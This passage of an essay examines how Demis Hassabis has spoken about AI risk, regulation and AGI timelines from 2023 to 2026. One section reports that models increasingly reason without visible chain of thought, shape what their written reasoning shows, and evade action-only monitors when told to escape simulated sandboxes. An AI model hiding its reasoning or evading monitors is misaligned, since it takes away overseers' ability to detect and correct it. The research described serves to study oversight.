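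AFP wrote that Hassabis and Hinton "insisted on a need for strong regulation", but nothing in Hassabis's quoted words is about how strong the rules should be. The Brussels Times used "properly" in its headline instead, which is closer to what he said. Nimble rules can be strict or lenient, and he didn't say which he wanted.

His two examples suggest stricter rules than his adjectives do. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it, and aviation regulators can ground a whole type of aircraft. If governments treated advanced AI the same way, developers would have to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, and AFP's word "strong" would be fair. Hassabis more likely meant that the medical regulator should oversee medical AI and the transport regulator should oversee driverless cars.

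There is a good case for that. A medical regulator already knows the harm a wrong diagnosis can do and how to run a trial, and a law written around the models of 2024 would have gone out of date very quickly. But a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any single sector. The same system may write software, give medical advice and plan a journey. Loss of control could also begin while a company is still training or testing a model, before any hospital or airline has bought it, and rules on healthcare and transport wouldn't cover that.

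Waiting to see how the technology develops is also hard to reconcile with the "exceptional care and foresight" he spoke of in his lecture the next day. Governments have improved road safety by learning from crashes, which works because no single crash is a catastrophe for society. Rules to prevent an irreversible harm have to be in place before it happens. Hassabis could reply that early rules would probably have been the wrong ones, since nobody in 2024 knew what an AGI would look like. That is a fair point, but legislation is slow. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, and a government that waits for clear evidence may not have that long to act.

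In June 2026 he was still asking for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep pace (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

### The black-box forecast

Regulators in health and transport can rely on tests partly because engineers and doctors understand much of what they are testing. AI developers understand their products far less well. Hinton explained in his Nobel interview that a neural network "has extracted its structure from the data". Nobody programmed that structure. People call AI a black box because its developers can look at all the billions of numbers inside a network and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

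In November 2024, Hassabis forecast that AI would stop being a black box within five years. If he is right, both risks he named become easier to manage. Developers could look for dangerous knowledge or hidden aims inside a model before releasing it, and inspectors could check their claims.

The evidence from 2026 is discouraging so far. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check this text for signs of trouble. The text is only an indirect and possibly incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer, but reading it has been one of the best tools available. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written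 reasoning shows when asked to do so.

The change may be hard to avoid. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that models' ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If that continues, better pretraining will make models' notes less informative as it makes the models more capable.

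The forecast could still come true, because researchers might learn to read the networks themselves even as the notes become less useful. Three of the five years remain, and progress in AI has surprised people before. People also haven't agreed on how well a system must be understood before it stops being a black box, so Hassabis could be partly right in 2029 if researchers can explain some kinds of behaviour and not others.

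For now, though, the institute says that no other method can fully replace visible reasoning. It also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them. When a monitor could see only the models' actions, recent models evaded it more often than earlier ones had.

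## Comparison with the extinction-risk statement he signed in 2023

Eighteen months before Nobel Week, Hassabis signed a statement that called on the world to make preventing extinction from AI a priority. None of his quoted remarks from the Nobel period is as stark, but they are much like what he said in July 2023, when an interviewer asked him about his signature. The contrast is mostly between a sentence that an advocacy group published and his own way of talking about risk, so it is not good evidence that he had become less worried or toned down his views for Stockholm.

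### What he signed

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, gives the full one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of neural networks), Sam Altman (the head of OpenAI) and some 350 other prominent people also signed it. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion".

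The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so signing it commits a person to very little. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could still sign in good faith, because even an unlikely disaster can be worth guarding against. The statement also doesn't say how extinction might come about, so people who fear an engineered pandemic and people who fear a machine takeover can both sign it. The headline of the press release went further and described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that the statement itself doesn't make.

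### How he explained his signature

On 10 July 2023, six weeks after the statement came out, Hassabis appeared on the technology podcast Decoder. Its host, Nilay Patel, asked how he reconciled the warning with his push to win in the market. According to the machine transcript in The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023), Hassabis said he had signed to point out something people should consider "in the limit", as systems got closer to AGI. He added "I don't think it's likely", and said he didn't know the time scales. He said "We're nowhere near that now", but he didn't want people to start thinking about such questions "on the eve of them happening". He wanted to use the next five or ten years for research, above all on better tests of what advanced systems can do.

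Hassabis did not use the word "extinction" in that answer. When Patel asked whether combining AI systems might make them behave in ways nobody had predicted, he agreed that researchers should study this in advance. But he then described the danger as bad actors, including states, getting hold of such capabilities. So he was already steering questions about loss of control towards misuse in 2023. He hoped for international safeguards but couldn't say how likely they were. He told Patel "I don't have any answers for you" about who should have access to powerful open models, because he thought society as a whole had to decide.

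He spoke more urgently that October, shortly before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. In an interview with The Guardian, he said people should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, where countries had taken too long to coordinate a response. "We can't afford the same delay with AI", he said. He proposed starting with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. The article lists the "existential threat" from super-intelligent systems among the dangers he wanted the world to tackle, but that phrase appears in the newspaper's own sentence, not in a quotation.

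The statement, his own remarks from 2023 and his remarks from the Nobel period compare as follows:

| | The statement, May 2023 | Hassabis's own words, 2023 | Hassabis's own words, Nobel period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Human extinction | Not named | Not named |
| Cause | Not given | Mostly bad actors, including states | Bad actors; more advanced systems, in ways he left open |
| Urgency | A global priority, with no date | "Nowhere near" in July; no time for delay in October | "A few years to get our act together" |
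| Remedy | None | Research, tests, international rules, a body like the IPCC | Research, international cooperation, rules that adapt quickly |

The last two columns are very similar. The clearest difference is that in October 2023 he proposed a particular institution, while in Stockholm he asked more generally for cooperation and for discussion of new institutions.

### How much he talked about risk

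In Stockholm, risk took up about 4% of the slides in Hassabis's Nobel lecture and about 5% of his 6 December interview. On Decoder in 2023, the questions about the statement, bad actors and regulation took up nearly seven minutes of a conversation that lasted about 56, or 12%.

The interviewers determined two of those proportions, and Patel raised the extinction statement because it was recent news. The lecture is better evidence because Hassabis chose the slides himself. But a Nobel lecture is supposed to be about the prizewinning work, and Hinton also used his to explain science, in his case the Boltzmann machine, an early type of neural network.

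Hinton spoke at the banquet on 10 December, and BetaKit published the text of his speech in *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"*. He briefly mentioned what AI could do for productivity, then warned about its use for surveillance and crime, and about the viruses and weapons it might help people make. He repeated his warning about losing control of machines more intelligent than people, which he called a longer-term existential threat. He argued that companies chasing short-term profits would not put safety first.

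Hinton and Hassabis had both signed the 2023 statement, but only Hinton repeated its central claim in Stockholm. His example shows that laureates were free to mention extinction that week. Speaking about it may have been easier for Hinton because he no longer worked for Google, though he also seems to think the danger is greater than Hassabis does.

### The dates he gave for AGI

If Hassabis came to expect AGI much sooner after 2023, that could explain a change in how he talked about risk. The evidence for his forecasts varies in quality. The 2024 forecasts come from a listener's notes on Google DeepMind's own podcast, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, and from *Demis Hassabis*, an entry on the prediction-logging website Boys Who Cried AI that doesn't say where he made the forecast. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes his estimate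 from early 2025, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports his May 2026 estimate.

| When he spoke | What he said | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | No date for AGI; "five, 10, whatever it is years" to study its risks | 2028–2033 for the research |
| August 2024 | He wouldn't be surprised by AGI "in the next decade" | By 2034 |
| 2024, occasion unknown | "a five- to ten-year kind of time frame" | 2029–2034 |
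| Early 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 2028–2030 |
| May 2026 | Four years, or even sooner | By 2030 |

Hassabis gives no date for AGI in AP Archive's clip of the Stockholm news conference. When he says "5 to 10 years" there, he is referring only to his hopes for drug discovery.

The early end of his range hardly moved in those three years. He mainly dropped the later dates, which Axios attributed to his growing confidence in the industry's technical approach. On the 2024 podcast he also described DeepMind, founded in 2010, as a 20-year project that was on track, which again points to about 2030. His language became more urgent as that date approached, which could have happened without any change in his estimate.

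His language changed quickly in 2026. In January he called talk of the singularity "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a machine-made summary of a Bloomberg interview. The singularity is the point at which AI begins to transform the world faster than people can follow. In May he said humanity was standing in the singularity's "foothills". The two remarks don't strictly conflict, since foothills come before the mountain, but most people would hear different messages in them.

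### His warnings since Stockholm

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. A few weeks later, in an interview with TIME, he distinguished misuse from the risk of AGI itself. By June 2026 he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

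Hassabis made his fullest statement on risk in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and named threats to cybersecurity and the nuclear and biological risks that might soon follow. He also wrote that people would need safeguards "to maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems", systems that act on their own and build better versions of themselves. This describes loss of control far more directly than any of his quoted remarks from the Nobel period.

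The remedy was also much more specific. Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of its funding, and the federal government would oversee it. The body would test the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and signs of deception. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if necessary.

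Events in Washington may have influenced his timing. In an Axios interview published with the essay, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he called the US government's treatment of Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". An export-control order had frozen Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. A standards body would protect the public, but it would also spare companies such as Google that kind of surprise.

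Hassabis told Axios that recent AI-driven cyber risks were "warning shots", and that open models beyond any government's control could have the same abilities, and more serious ones, within 18 months. He used the same metaphor in Dublin on 14 October and said that "major" incidents could happen within two years unless developers made their systems safer (Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Could Cause 'Major' Incidents Within 2 Years Without Safeguards* (2026)). The periods covered by these forecasts end between early and late 2028, so the forecasts are much easier to test than his warnings from 2024.

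Hassabis still didn't mention extinction in the essay. Mowshowitz (2026), who collected reactions to it in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, praised the proposal but complained that Hassabis "won't name what the downside risks actually are". Hassabis had written that "even the experts disagree". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, replied that the experts disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%. A reader who didn't know this could think Hassabis was describing an ordinary technical dispute.

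### Why he sounded milder in Stockholm

The apparent difference has four plausible explanations: his beliefs had changed, he focused on science because the prize was for chemistry, he softened his words because of his duties at Google, or his remarks did not really differ from the statement.

If he had become less worried, his own words would have been strong in 2023 and weaker afterwards. The Guardian interview fits that pattern, but little else does. Only six weeks after signing the statement, he told Patel that the worst outcome was unlikely. On the August 2024 podcast he placed himself "in the middle", between people who see no risk and people like Hinton who see a lot. His warnings became stronger after Stockholm. He may have relaxed during 2024 and become alarmed again later, but he has never said so.

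The chemistry prize explains why Hassabis spent so little time on risk. He said more about risk when asked, as at *Nobel Minds*, and Hinton's lecture was also about science. But the prize can't explain why Hassabis remained vague when asked directly, or why he avoided the word "extinction" in a 2026 personal essay about AGI.

His duties at Google are harder to assess. He was already running Google DeepMind when he signed the 2023 statement, so the job didn't stop him from endorsing its wording. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he gave up the post of chief executive on 5 August 2026. If the job had been holding him back, we would expect him to have spoken more freely afterwards. Yet he had published his most demanding proposals three weeks earlier, and in Dublin he asked for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities (*AI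 systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry*, The Irish Times, 2026). This is a weak test, because he stayed on as Google DeepMind's chair and became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He may also have known when he published the proposals in July that he was about to step aside.

The evidence best supports the view that Hassabis's position changed little between 2023 and 2024. In both years he thought that existing systems were not the danger, that AGI might be, and that people should use the time before then for research and international agreement. He had less time to discuss this in Stockholm. His job at Google may still affect his wording, and nobody can rule that out while he works there.

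### Words and conduct

A harsher objection is that Hassabis gives up nothing by issuing warnings while his company races to build the technology he warns about. Mowshowitz, who applauds the 2026 essay, says such calls risk becoming "only cheap talk" if no consequences follow.

His best evidence concerns a pledge Hassabis signed in 2018 on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Unlike the extinction statement, this pledge committed its signatories to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of such weapons. Google's AI principles of that year also ruled out weapons and surveillance. Google dropped those exclusions in 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. In 2026 the company signed a contract with the Pentagon that, by Mowshowitz's account, lets it use Google's models for essentially anything it wants,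 including autonomous weapons.

More than 600 colleagues had signed an open letter against the contract, and Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over it. Turner says he had messaged Hassabis directly to propose a review body, and that Hassabis referred him to two policy staff who did not pursue the proposal. Hassabis maintains that "nothing's changed about our principles", which is hard to reconcile with the removal of an explicit ban. As Mowshowitz acknowledges, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, may have overruled Hassabis. If so, Hassabis has less power to keep AI safe inside Google than his title suggests.

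Hassabis's general answer to such criticism is that careful developers should be at the frontier. He told Patel in 2023 that his team wanted to be "first to do these things and do them responsibly and boldly". If AGI is coming anyway, a cautious laboratory that drops out leaves the work to less cautious ones. This is a serious argument, but it works only if the laboratory stays cautious under pressure and has enough of a lead to slow down when it needs to. Hassabis wrote in July 2026 that the field wasn't giving itself "the time and space" to get the next step right, and the weapons decision suggests that Google's own limits may not hold.

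Rules that bind every laboratory would ease that problem, so his call for a standards body is more than rhetoric if he means it to have real power. Critics doubt that it would have enough power. The plan focuses on models that companies intend to release, so a laboratory might escape review by keeping a powerful model to itself and using it to build the next one. Companies would also fund the body that judges them, and could come to dominate it.
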